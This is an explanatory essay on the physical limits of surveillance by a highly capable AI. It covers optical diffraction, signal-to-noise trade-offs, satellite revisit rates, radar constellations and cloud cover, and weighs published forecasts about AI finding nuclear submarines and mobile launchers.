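# Physical limits on what a very capable AI could observe and control

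## The claim that an advanced AI would see everything

Surveillance means watching people, places or objects over a period of time, usually to act on the findings. States do it with satellites, aircraft, underwater microphones, street cameras, telephone records and informants. Since 2024, several prominent writers on artificial intelligence have argued that advanced AI could transform surveillance, perhaps by finding nuclear submarines that no navy can find today or working out the political opinions of every citizen in a country. In looser discussion, people assume that such a machine would know more or less everything that happens on Earth.

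The claim is usually about a superintelligence, an AI with cognitive ability far above any human's. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, while remaining "bound by the physical laws of our universe". This generous definition helps the argument because whatever such an AI cannot do, a weaker one cannot do either. But unlimited cognitive ability does not include sensors, so an AI could fit the definition and still have no camera pointed at the road it needs to watch.

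### What the authors wrote

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that improved sensor networks and analysis "could locate even the quietest current nuclear submarines", and mobile missile launchers too. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could then slip behind enemy lines to find and sabotage the weapons. He thought the side with superintelligence would probably be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He also wrote that AIs loyal to a dictator could "individually assess every citizen for dissent". He conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow things down.

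*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, is more cautiously worded. It lists "possible superweapons", including a "transparent ocean" that would reveal where nuclear submarines are, and says that AIs "might be able to pinpoint all hardened mobile nuclear launchers". It also says that an AI-driven surveillance apparatus might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

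Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone into the most detail. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, then read and make sense of all electronic communications. It might do the same for spoken conversation, "if recording devices can be built or commandeered". A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who had never expressed their disagreement in word or deed. Amodei also called it possible that powerful AI could devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, though he said this might not be feasible. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described authoritarian control through mass surveillance as a "likely path" if individuals do not gain more power over the technology. He wrote this in a blog post of early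 2025, quoted in Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments*.

Other versions of the claim require much less of the AI. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, giving personal views in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) on the blog Windows on Theory, worried about AI that could analyse data governments already hold or can buy, and identify the people in anonymous records. East Germany needed one percent of its population as informants, on top of a full-time secret police. Barak argued that a state could replace such people with AI agents without advances in the "world of atoms" or genius-level AI. A September 2025 article from City St George's, a university in London, predicted only that it would become "harder to remain unseen", even for the quietest submarine.

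Nearly all the verbs in these passages are "could" and "might", and none of the passages contains the word "omniscient". Most of the forecasts also include hardware. Aschenbrenner's includes new sensors, drones and robot factories, and Amodei's includes the recording devices. Barak's needs the least new equipment, because other people have already collected the data.

### Four claims in one word

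The word "omniscient" covers four abilities that differ enormously in difficulty. The easiest is targeted surveillance, or watching a chosen person, place or object closely. Police forces and intelligence services already do this. It is easiest because the watcher knows roughly where to start and can concentrate every available sensor on one spot.

Exhaustive surveillance means watching every member of a class. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues about launchers is of this kind because it says "all". The word matters because a state deters attack through its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and a few surviving weapons may be enough for that. The policy analyst Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, said that destroying an arsenal in one blow would require pinpointing all of it. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can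 Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to track the victim's submarines in real time, destroy them all within minutes, and deal with its mobile launchers and early-warning system in the same operation.

Suppose an observer has a 95 percent chance of finding any given truck, and each search succeeds or fails independently. The chance of finding all of fifty trucks is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all fifty, the observer would need about a 99.8 percent chance of finding each one. Real misses often come in groups, because one bank of cloud can hide many trucks, so the true chance of finding them all could be higher or lower. Even so, success at finding single targets is weak evidence of an ability to find every one.

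Watching everything all the time is even harder, because the observer has no list of targets and must cover every place continuously in case something there matters. The reading of all the world's communications that Amodei describes comes close to this for one kind of signal, which people have already put into electronic form. No comparable electronic record exists for the contents of barns, forests and the deep sea.

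The last ability is predicting or inferring what no sensor observed, such as a secret opinion or tomorrow's route. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this idea in 1814, when he imagined an intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain". He assumed that it already knew the position of every object and all the forces acting on them, which is information that surveillance would have to collect. Heninger and Johnson answered that real instruments have finite precision, and that in chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow until long-range forecasts become worthless.

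Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong doubted that much followed from this. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* pointed out that an AI can far exceed human ability without being omniscient. Another wrote that people cope with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. Both objections seem right, and the second applies directly to surveillance, since an observer who cannot predict a truck's route may do just as well by waiting at the one bridge it has to cross.

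### From a truck to a response

Any act of surveillance passes through a chain of physical steps. Take a truck on a country road and a satellite with a camera.

1. The truck gives off a signal. By day it reflects sunlight; at any hour its engine radiates heat, and the driver's phone may be transmitting.
2. The signal crosses a medium. Clear air lets the sunlight through, but thick cloud scatters it, and then the camera records the top of the cloud.
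3. A sensor records the signal, provided that the satellite is in the right part of the sky and its lens is large enough to tell a truck from a car.
4. A link carries the recording to someone who can use it. The satellite may have to hold the picture until it passes over a ground station.
5. A computer or a human analyst interprets the picture: this patch is a truck, and perhaps it is the same truck as yesterday's.
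6. Something acts. A patrol car sets out, or a camera further along the road turns to look.

The whole chain can perform no better than its weakest step. If cloud covers the road half the time, this camera cannot find the truck more than half the time, however good the other five steps are. Delay also limits the search. Suppose the picture waits 15 minutes for a ground station, an analyst takes 10 minutes to study it, and the patrol needs 5 minutes to get moving. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck is by then up to 30 kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If a superintelligence that needs no time at all replaces the analyst, the delay falls to 20 minutes and the circle to about 1,250 square kilometres. That cuts the search area by more than half, but the patrol still has to find the truck, and faster thinking at step 5 cannot shrink the circle any further.

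It could also use the road map and the driver's habits to narrow the search from the whole circle to perhaps three or four junctions. Under the data processing inequality, a rule in information theory, no calculation performed on a recording can yield more information about the truck than the recording contains. The map and the driver's habits help only because they are additional information, which had to come from earlier observation.

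A watcher can often find the same truck through several chains of evidence: a toll gate logs its number plate, a phone network logs the driver's position, and a warehouse logs the delivery. A weak link ruins only its own chain. If three independent chains each have a 50 percent chance of finding the truck, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent, and a driver who wants to disappear must break all three. Much of the disagreement about AI and surveillance is about how many chains a target has. A city resident with a phone and a bank card has dozens, while a submerged ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered boat that carries nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden, has very few.

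### Signal, noise and false alarms

Even an unbroken chain delivers a signal mixed with background. Electronics produce random readings, and gravel, shadows and wet asphalt vary in brightness. The signal-to-noise ratio is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the strength of the background. For a sensor that must pick out a truck, only the background's random variation matters, because a computer can subtract anything constant.

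Suppose a sensor delivers one brightness reading for each of a million patches of road, and 100 of the patches hold a truck. Readings from the empty patches form a bell curve around an average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A truck adds 3 units, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 3. The computer has to pick a threshold above the average and report a truck wherever the reading exceeds it. Sometimes it will report a truck on an empty patch, which is a false alarm.

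| Threshold (units above average) | Trucks found | Trucks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 16 | about 22,700 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | about 1,350 |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | about 32 |

With the low threshold, the computer finds most of the trucks but raises roughly 270 false alarms for every real one. With the high threshold, a third of its reports are correct, but it misses most of the trucks. No threshold avoids both problems, and greater intelligence does not help if these readings are the only data. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics, identifies the rule that misses the fewest targets for a given rate of false alarms. For readings like these, that rule is a simple threshold, which a person could apply as well as a superintelligence.

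More data helps. Averaging four independent readings of each patch halves the noise, which doubles the ratio to 6. With the threshold at 2 of the original units, the computer finds about 98 of the 100 trucks, and false alarms drop from about 22,700 to about 32. But the trucks have to stay where they are for all four readings, or the observer has to follow them from patch to patch. A capable AI can also use information that a single brightness number leaves out, such as the shape of the patch or whether a truck could have reached it since the last picture. And it can check thousands of doubtful reports that would have exhausted a team of human analysts. Amodei made this point about street conversations, which a government could have recorded before but could hardly have sorted through.

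How good the ratio must be depends on how much each kind of error harms the watcher. A test for disloyalty that wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal people would falsely accuse about a million people in a country of 100 million. A court could not use such a test, but a dictator might find it useful. An attacker trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal has to worry more about misses, because a single missed submarine can still destroy cities. If the attacker lowers the detection threshold to catch every submarine, it fires weapons at empty water. The same level of sensing and analysis could therefore be enough for repression but far from enough for a disarming strike.

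### Construction, opposition and physics

The links in a chain can fail for three kinds of reasons, and extra intelligence affects each kind differently. The first is that nobody has built the equipment yet. The recording devices in Amodei's forecast and Aschenbrenner's sensor networks are examples. Such limits can be overcome with money, factories and time, and an AI that designs better sensors could shorten the wait. Hacking could eliminate the wait where suitable devices already exist, since a hacked phone can serve as a microphone in any room its owner carries it into. But hacking requires a connected device. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a reply to Aschenbrenner, notes that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

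People can also hide from observation. The truck driver can switch off the phone, wait for cloud cover, change the plates or park under a bridge. States can do far more. Goldstein and Salib expected nuclear powers to harden their arsenals if AI began to threaten them, in the extreme case with systems that launch automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned that AI could itself generate elaborate deceptions, and a government with something to hide could use them. Stefanick (2025) judged that protective measures for ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) are very likely to improve faster than the threats, and that SSBNs will probably remain reliable for 20 years and beyond.

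Amodei disagrees in general terms. He argued that only someone with comparably powerful AI will be able to defend against the tools of an AI-equipped state. That is persuasive for drones fighting drones or software defending against software. It is less persuasive for hiding, where switching off a device or covering it with a tarpaulin may be enough. However, the hider still has to know which traces to conceal, and a much smarter watcher may think of one that the hider did not.

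The laws of physics set the remaining limits, which neither money nor cunning can change. These laws usually determine how much effort it takes to detect an object at a given distance, and seldom make it undetectable in every circumstance. Goldstein and Salib, who warned against imagining "godlike" AIs, gave the example of a submarine's engine noise, of which only so much usable information can travel through churning seawater. An AI cannot make the water carry more. It could recommend placing microphones closer to the submarine, where the sound is stronger, but covering an ocean would require a great many microphones and take years.

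## How much detail a distant sensor can record

Physics sets an exact limit on the detail a camera in orbit can record. A simple formula gives this limit from the colour of the light, the distance to the ground and the width of the camera's mirror or lens. Intelligence can help build the mirror, but it cannot change the limit set by these three quantities.

### The diffraction limit

Light travels as a wave. When light from a lamp on the ground reaches a telescope, the mirror focuses it to a spot where the waves from every part of the mirror arrive in step, crest on crest. Slightly to one side of that spot, waves from one edge of the mirror have travelled further than waves from the other edge. Where that difference is about one wavelength, each wave from one half of the mirror arrives half a wavelength out of step with a wave from the other half, and the two cancel. Even a perfect mirror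 therefore images the lamp as a small blob with a dark edge. The blob is smaller for a wider mirror and larger for a longer wavelength.

For a slit, the angle from the centre of the blob to its dark edge is the wavelength divided by the width of the slit. A round mirror has less area towards its sides than a square one, which pushes the dark edge outward by a factor of 1.22. By convention, two lamps count as separate when the centre of one blob falls on the dark edge of the other. Multiplying the angle by the distance gives the diffraction limit, the best resolution that an aperture (the opening that collects the light) allows:

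smallest detail ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture diameter

The table gives the result for green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. The Hubble Space Telescope has a 2.4-metre mirror. Geostationary orbit is the height at which a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

| Mirror diameter | Distance | Smallest detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 250 km | 7 cm |
| 2.4 m | 500 km | 14 cm |
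| 2.4 m | 35,786 km (geostationary) | 10 m |
| 24 m | 35,786 km | 1 m |
| 34 m | 500 km | 1 cm |

A sensor can record finer detail if it flies lower, has a wider mirror or uses shorter wavelengths. Shorter wavelengths help only to a limited extent, because the atmosphere absorbs nearly all ultraviolet light below about 300 nanometres, and going from 550 to 300 would shrink the blob by less than half. To see unlit objects at night, the camera has to use the heat radiation they give off. Its wavelength is around 10 micrometres, about 18 times that of green light, so the mirror that records details of 7 cm by day from 250 km records details of about 1.3 m in the dark.

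### Air and scarce light

Turbulent air bends light by roughly one second of arc, or five millionths of a radian. When a telescope on the ground looks up at a satellite 500 km away, the bending happens close to the telescope and grows over the whole distance into a blur of about 2.4 m. For a satellite looking down, most of the bending happens in the last few kilometres above the target, and the same angle over 2 km blurs the image by only 1 cm. Air therefore does little harm to images taken with a 2.4 m mirror, but it could spoil much of the benefit of a 34 m one.

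Light also arrives in separate packets, called photons, and the number that reach the sensor varies at random. If a patch of ground delivers 100 photons, the count varies by about 10 percent, enough to hide a faint marking. With 10,000 photons, the variation falls to 1 percent. A longer exposure collects more photons, but a satellite at 250 km passes over the ground at about 7.5 km a second, so the scene shifts by 10 cm every 13 microseconds and the image blurs. Designers reduce the blur by turning the satellite to follow the ground, or by shifting the accumulating signal across the detector in step with the moving image.

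### What software can restore

Diffraction softens fine detail and removes detail below a certain size. When a 2.4 m mirror images black and white stripes that repeat every 5 cm from 250 km away, the detector records an even grey. A plain grey panel of the same brightness produces the same picture, so by the data processing inequality, no program can determine from the picture which of the two was photographed.

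Companies sell sharpened images. Airbus uses an AI algorithm to turn 30 cm pictures from its Pléiades Neo satellites into 15 cm ones, according to Sensors and Systems. Some of the added sharpness may be real detail that was present but faint. The rest comes from what the algorithm learned from other pictures about how roofs and cars usually look. A more capable AI would have more of this knowledge. It could compare a blurred truck with every model on the market and identify the only one that fits, but it could not read an unfamiliar slogan on the truck's roof if the letters were too small for the satellite's mirror to resolve.

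Software can also locate things more precisely than the camera can resolve them. If 10,000 photons from a lone lamp form a blob 14 cm wide, software can in principle measure the blob's centre to about a hundredth of that width, though two lamps close together can still look like one.

Taking many frames helps when the detector's pixels are too coarse to record all the detail the mirror can resolve. Each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, and a computer can interleave the samples to recover detail down to the diffraction limit. It can also average out noise, or pick the frames taken when the air was steadiest.

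Several mirrors working together can resolve finer detail than any one of them alone. Two 2.4 m mirrors 24 m apart could separate points about 1 m apart from geostationary orbit, at least along the line joining the mirrors. The system must combine their light with the path lengths matched to a small fraction of a wavelength. Ten such mirrors spread over a 24 m circle would cover more directions, but would collect only a tenth of the light of a single 24 m mirror. A swarm of small camera satellites cannot get the same result by pooling ordinary photographs, because a photograph records the brightness of the light but not the timing of its waves, which is needed to combine it.

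### Radar

Radar receivers do record that timing, so radar can escape the limit set by antenna size. The Finnish company ICEYE operates satellites whose radar works at 9.65 GHz, according to the European Space Agency, which corresponds to a wavelength of 3.1 cm. By the diffraction formula, the smallest detail a fixed 3 m antenna could resolve at that wavelength from 500 km away is more than 6 km across.

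Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the satellite's motion to imitate a much larger antenna. The satellite sends thousands of pulses a second as it flies and stores every echo. A computer then adds the echoes together with the delays they would have had across the larger antenna. The smallest detail the radar can resolve along the flight path is roughly the wavelength times the distance to the target, divided by twice the length of path used. For 16 cm detail from 500 km, that length is about 49 km, which the satellite covers in six or seven seconds. It has to keep its beam on the target throughout, which eoPortal's *ICEYE Microsatellites Constellation* calls spotlight mode.

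Detail in the other direction, away from the radar, depends on how precisely the radar can time its echoes. A signal that spans a wider band of frequencies allows finer timing. Because the pulse travels out and back, the smallest separation the radar can distinguish is the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. A bandwidth of 600 MHz gives 25 cm, 1,200 MHz gives 12.5 cm and 1,800 MHz gives 8.3 cm. These distances are measured along the slanting beam, and the equivalent distances on flat ground are larger. At 50 degrees from the vertical, 12.5 cm becomes 16 cm and 8.3 cm becomes 11 cm.

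ICEYE advertises the same figures. In September 2025, it began selling radar images with resolution as fine as 16 cm (ICEYE, 2025). *ICEYE unveils Gen5 radar satellite with resolution as fine as 11 cm* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that the company announced its Gen5 satellite on 16 November. Government customers can use 1,800 MHz of bandwidth to get 11 cm resolution, subject to international rules on radio frequencies, and other customers get 1,200 MHz and 16 cm. The 11 cm is a design figure for a newly announced satellite. Even so, resolution has improved fast. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives 25 m for the first SAR satellite in 1978 and 8 m for a Canadian one in 1995.

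Distance does not appear in the range formula, but a radar needs more power to record distant objects. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. Fetter and Sankaran put SAR resolution about ten times worse when the radar scans large areas. Ordinary SAR images also show moving objects in the wrong place. If a truck 600 km away is approaching the radar at 10 m a second, it appears about 800 m from its true position. Radar does not detect paint, so even an 11 cm radar image will not show a printed number.

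### What each level of detail reveals

American imagery analysts grade pictures on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. It defines each level by tasks that a trained analyst can perform with the picture. The published scale for ordinary photography includes these examples, with the approximate detail that goes with them:

| Level | Detail on the ground | Example of a task |
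|---|---|---|
| 1 | coarser than 9 m | tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield |
| 3 | 2.5 to 4.5 m | detect a train, but not its separate wagons |
| 4 | 1.2 to 2.5 m | identify tracked vehicles by general type |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1.2 m | tell a mobile missile launcher from a support van at a known base |
| 6 | 0.4 to 0.75 m | identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
| 7 | 0.2 to 0.4 m | identify ladders and vents on electronics vans |
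| 8 | 0.1 to 0.2 m | identify a vehicle's windscreen wipers |
| 9 | finer than 0.1 m | identify registration numbers on trucks |

The launcher example assumes a known base and no camouflage. Without those conditions, even excellent pictures may not identify a launcher. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Soviet programme of the 1980s to put a nuclear missile in a vehicle that looked like a common semi-truck. They concluded that the sharpest satellite imagery could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real semi-trucks on Soviet roads.

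Recognising a person takes much finer detail. The international standard for video surveillance, IEC 62676-4, recommends about 8 mm per pixel for recognising someone the viewer already knows and 4 mm for identifying a stranger. Resolving 4 mm from 250 km would need a mirror 42 m across, and turbulence would probably blur the face anyway. A satellite overhead also mostly sees the tops of people's heads. A street camera 100 m away needs a lens less than 2 cm wide for the same detail, so cheap cameras would suit a watcher interested in faces better than a very large satellite. An AI watching from orbit might still work out who someone is from the house they left and the car they got into.

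### The sharpest pictures so far

Governments keep the performance of their spy satellites secret, but on 30 August 2019 President Trump tweeted a picture from one, showing a damaged launch pad at Iran's Imam Khomeini Space Centre. Melissa Hanham, a satellite imagery expert, told KPBS (2019) that it was so clear that she did not believe it came from a satellite. The amateur satellite watcher Marco Langbroek worked out the viewing angle from the apparent shape of the circular pad and found that it matched the orbit of USA 224, an American spy satellite. He and the researcher Christiaan Triebert also used the shadows of nearby towers to estimate when the picture was taken. USA 224 had flown near the site at 9:44 GMT, within the 9 to 10 GMT window that Janes, a defence publisher, estimated from the shadows. The astronomer Cees Bassa also traced the picture to USA 224, in an analysis published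 by the space writer Leonard David.

Outside estimates generally put the detail in the tweeted image at around 10 cm. The original may have been sharper, since Janes noted that the tweet appeared to show a photograph of a briefing document. The size of the satellite's mirror is also secret, but observers usually assume it is about as wide as Hubble's, which is 2.4 m. A mirror that wide can resolve 10 cm from about 360 km away, a plausible distance for a slanting view from low orbit. The image is therefore consistent with a large, well-made conventional telescope.

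Commercial cameras are not far behind. SI Imaging Services lists a resolution of 25 cm for SpaceEye-T, a satellite launched in March 2025 that images a strip 12 km wide from an altitude of 500 km. The operator claims in Spatial Source's *Geoimage announces global access to SpaceEye-T* (2026) that it is the sharpest commercial optical satellite available. NASA (2026) reports that the American Legion satellites offer a resolution of up to 30 cm, and Airbus' *40 years of geospatial innovation* announces a successor to Pléiades Neo in the 20 cm class.

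These figures usually describe the spacing of pixels on the ground, not resolution. It takes at least two pixels to show a gap between two objects, so an image with 25 cm pixels can resolve details of about 50 cm. Albedo, an American company, had set out to sell 10 cm pictures, but a reader on the forum Hacker News calculated that a 1 m mirror at 250 km could resolve only 17 cm. Albedo's founder, posting as topherhaddad, agreed that pixel spacing was not the true definition of resolution and said the company's main goal was level 7 on the NIIRS scale.

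Albedo tried to get sharper pictures by flying lower. Halving a satellite's altitude halves the size of the smallest detail it can record with the same mirror, but the thin air at lower altitudes drags on the satellite and eventually brings it down. Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026) describes the company's first satellite, launched in March 2025. The drag was 12 percent better than the design target, and from measurements at 350 to 380 km the company projected a five-year life at 275 km. But one of the four gyroscopes that pointed the satellite failed after a month, and another began to fail while engineers were still focusing the telescope. By then they could make out cars, but they never reached a resolution of 10 cm, and they lost contact with the satellite after nine months.

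Albedo blamed gyroscope lubricant that could not withstand the heat, and counted 98 percent of the technology for 10 cm pictures as validated. That figure is generous, because the camera never came into full focus. But the fault was an ordinary engineering mistake that a more capable designer might have caught before launch. The satellite's heat images, though far coarser, were already useful. They distinguished individual coke ovens from their smokestacks, and artificial turf from living plants, which Albedo considers a good stand-in for detecting camouflage.

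Geostationary cameras record less detail but can watch one region continuously. China's Gaofen-4, launched in 2015, records detail of about 50 m. Its much larger successor, Yaogan-41, followed in December 2023, but China has not published its resolution. The rocket's nose cone was about 5 m wide, so a rigid one-piece mirror could have been perhaps 4.5 m across, which would limit detail to 5.3 m in green light. A folding mirror could be wider and record finer detail. The James Webb Space Telescope's is 6.5 m across and could record detail of 3.7 m from geostationary orbit if its makers had polished it for green light. In the 2010s DARPA, the American defence research agency, worked on a folding membrane lens about 20 m wide for geostationary imaging, but it tested only parts of the lens, on the ground.

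At a resolution of 5.3 m, an aircraft carrier is about 60 resolvable spots long and a large missile truck about four. Such a camera could follow the ship, but it would struggle to tell the truck from any other long vehicle. A sensor can also detect an object smaller than one spot if the object is bright enough. Fetter and Sankaran describe how American early-warning satellites in geostationary orbit detect missile launches by their hot exhaust, which stands out strongly against the ground.

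## How often satellites can look at the same place

A satellite has to fly low to record fine detail, and a low satellite cannot stay above one place. Gravity 500 km up is about 86 percent as strong as on the ground. A satellite at that height stays in orbit by moving sideways at 7.6 km a second, so that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as fast as it falls. It circles the planet every 95 minutes, and the point directly below it crosses the ground at about 7 km a second. To hover, it would have to fire rockets continuously. At an exhaust speed of 3 km a second, which is typical of satellite thrusters, it would burn half its mass in about four minutes.

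A geostationary satellite stays over the same place, but it is about 70 times as far from the ground as a low satellite. Aircraft can circle over a target, but Fetter and Sankaran point out that radar aircraft cannot operate over a rival's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable to air defences in a war. An observer who wants detailed pictures of places deep inside another country therefore depends mostly on low satellites, each of which passes out of view within minutes.

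### Mapping the whole Earth

A satellite looking straight down images a strip of ground as it passes. The width of the strip is the swath. Multiplying the swath by the ground speed gives the area that one satellite covers each second, so the average time between looks at any one place is:

mean interval ≈ Earth's surface area ÷ (number of satellites × swath × ground speed)

The Earth's surface has an area of about 510 million square kilometres. A satellite with a swath of 15 km and a ground speed of 7 km a second covers 105 square kilometres a second, so it needs 56 days to cover the whole surface.

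| Satellites | Mean interval between looks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 days |
| 56 | 1 day |
| 1,350 | 1 hour |
| 81,000 | 1 minute |

The number of satellites needed for an hourly map is within reach of current industry. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites in April 2024 and planned up to 42,000, according to Fetter and Sankaran. A map every minute would take nearly twice as many satellites as SpaceX planned, each with a large camera.

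The formula overstates how often satellites can look at the same place because it assumes that strips never overlap and that every camera runs all the time. An ordinary camera works only on the sunlit half of each orbit, which doubles the intervals in the table. Skipping the oceans reduces the amount of data but hardly reduces the number of satellites needed, since each satellite still has to cross the water to reach the next continent.

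A wider swath shortens the interval but usually reduces detail. A detector with a row of 30,000 pixels covers a strip 15 km wide if each pixel records 50 cm of ground, and a strip 120 km wide if each records 4 m. In 2024, the American company Planet had more than 150 shoebox-sized Dove satellites, which imaged the entire Earth every day at a resolution of 4 m. By the formula, 150 satellites working only in daylight can do this if each covers a strip at least 11 km wide. Such daily pictures will reveal a new building or a cleared forest, but they are little use for following a truck.

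How often satellites must photograph a target to follow it depends on the target and the traffic around it. A truck moving at 60 km an hour can be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres after an hour, but only about 3 square kilometres after a minute. Hourly pictures might be enough to follow it on an empty desert road, but hundreds of similar trucks may pass in an hour on a motorway. A capable AI could recognise the right one by its load or a patch of rust and follow it through longer gaps between pictures, but only if the truck is in the open when a satellite passes. If a truck takes 20 minutes to drive from one shed to another, a constellation that passes once an hour has a one-in-three chance of photographing it on the way.

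### Pointing at chosen places

Most detailed imaging satellites can turn to look sideways, which lets a watcher who already knows where to look see the place much more often. Suppose a satellite at 500 km can take a useful picture of any place from which it appears at least 30 degrees above the horizon. It can then photograph targets anywhere in a strip about 1,460 km wide, nearly a hundred times the width of its swath. With this width, the formula gives an average of one look at a chosen place every 14 hours with one satellite, or every hour with 14 satellites.

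Even when it passes directly overhead, the satellite can view the target for only about three and a half minutes. At any moment, it can view a target anywhere within a circle of 1.7 million square kilometres. About 300 such circles add up to the area of the Earth, but the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, and satellites bunch together near the northernmost and southernmost points of their orbits. Continuous coverage of any chosen place might therefore take 400 or 500 satellites.

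Real fleets photograph a place less often than the formula predicts. The formula gives 21 satellites about 18 daylight chances a day, but Planet's 21 SkySat satellites averaged six visits a day in 2024, possibly because operators prefer steeper views, which are sharper and less blocked by buildings. Fleets have still improved greatly since the 1980s, when two French SPOT satellites, which cost $200 million each to build, could image a target once a day at 10 m resolution. A SkySat costs less than $5 million and takes images at 0.5 m resolution, and Planet planned an upgraded fleet that could make up to 30 visits a day.

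Pointing does not increase the total area that a satellite can photograph. If it needs 10 seconds to turn and take each picture, it can photograph about 20 places while it passes over a region. That is enough to check a list of 20 suspicious warehouses, but checking every truck requires photographing the whole region, so the mapping formula applies again. Targeted surveillance may need dozens of satellites, while exhaustive surveillance needs thousands.

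An AI that used road maps and earlier pictures to narrow its search would need fewer satellites. Other sensors could also help. Fetter and Sankaran describe commercial satellites that locate radio transmitters by triangulation, so the observer might be able to work out where to point a camera from a single careless transmission.

Low satellites are also predictable. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calculated in its 2018 brief *What Can 24 Satellites Do for U.S. Missile Defense?* that 24 interceptor satellites at 300 km would leave the Korean peninsula uncovered more than 75 percent of the time, and noted that an adversary would know in advance when. A truck driver with a timetable of satellite passes could likewise wait in a shed until no satellite is overhead. This stops working once passes are so frequent that no gap is long enough for the drive.

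According to the same brief, 24 sensor satellites at an altitude of 1,350 km could keep any long-range missile within view of at least two of them throughout the middle of its flight. A missile hundreds of kilometres up stays above a distant satellite's horizon much longer than a truck does, and no buildings or hills block the view. The number of satellites needed therefore depends on the target and the detail required.

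### Darkness and cloud

An ordinary camera needs daylight and a reasonably clear sky. Over land, these coincide for about 30 percent of all hours on average, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and far less in some places and seasons. A satellite that passes every hour would therefore get about seven usable pictures a day on average, but none at night and perhaps none during several days of cloud. More ordinary cameras cannot fill these gaps, and thick cloud blocks heat cameras too.

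An observer is much less likely to get a clear view of several places at once. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather records for 2021 at the American submarine bases at Bangor and Kings Bay and the bomber bases at Minot and Whiteman. They counted an hour as usable if the sun was up and clouds covered less than a quarter of the sky. All four bases met this test at the same time in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent. At least three met it at the same time in less than 10 percent of the hours.

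They concluded that even continuous optical imagery from satellites should not significantly threaten nuclear forces. This seems right for forces that can move at short notice, because a clear picture of a bomber taken yesterday does not show where it is today. But an attacker can choose when to strike. It could wait for one of the 64 hours, which a good weather forecast might predict days ahead. The defender could read the same forecast and move its bombers before the sky cleared.

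### What radar adds

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night because it illuminates the ground with its own microwaves, which pass through cloud, though heavy rain or snow can spoil the picture. Transmitting them takes a lot of power. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) examined several designs for an American constellation that would make radar images and detect moving vehicles. It assumed each satellite would have enough battery capacity to run the radar at full power for 30 minutes of every 105-minute orbit. Such a satellite can image six regions the size of North Korea per orbit, for about five minutes each, but it cannot image everything it passes over.

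The office, which advises the US Congress on costs, compared fleets of 5, 9 and 21 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km. These are its results for the smallest and largest fleets over North Korea, with costs in 2007 dollars for development and 20 years of operation:

| | 5 satellites | 21 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a 1 m image | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average wait for a 0.1 m image | 71 minutes | 13 minutes |
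| Area imaged per day at 1 m | 340,000 km² | 1,270,000 km² |
| Area imaged per day at 0.1 m | 3,160 km² | 12,740 km² |
| Total cost | $26–40 billion | $66–94 billion |

Ten times finer detail cuts the area a radar fleet can image each day by a factor of about 100. The radar has to stay on each patch of ground for longer, may have to narrow its swath, and needs a steeper view, which leaves fewer places within reach. The larger fleet could image an area about ten times the size of North Korea every day at 1 m resolution, but only about a tenth of the country at 0.1 m.

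Fetter and Sankaran report that 21 satellites could image a given area at a resolution of 1 m only 20 to 40 percent of the time, and that raising the average to 75 percent would take 88 satellites, or 300 at a resolution of 0.1 m. Closing the remaining gap would take many more. If the satellites were scattered at random, increasing coverage from 75 to 99 percent of the time would require expanding the fleet from 88 to about 290, though careful spacing would reduce that number. At about $1 billion for each additional satellite, fleets of this size were unaffordable.

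Small commercial radar satellites are much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of an ICEYE satellite, one of this type, at $5 million to $10 million, and at least four other companies had announced radar constellations at less than $15 million per satellite. At ICEYE's cost, 300 satellites would take $1.5 billion to $3 billion to build, about a hundredth of the earlier figure.

However, each of these small radars can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs could survey per orbit, because it has a smaller antenna and less power. A hundred of them cost $500 million to $1 billion and together survey roughly as much area as one large satellite. The price of covering a square kilometre has therefore fallen much less than the price of a satellite, and exhaustive surveillance has become only somewhat cheaper. Targeted surveillance has become far cheaper, because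 a hundred small radars are in a hundred places at once and one of them can soon reach any chosen target.

### Vehicles on the move

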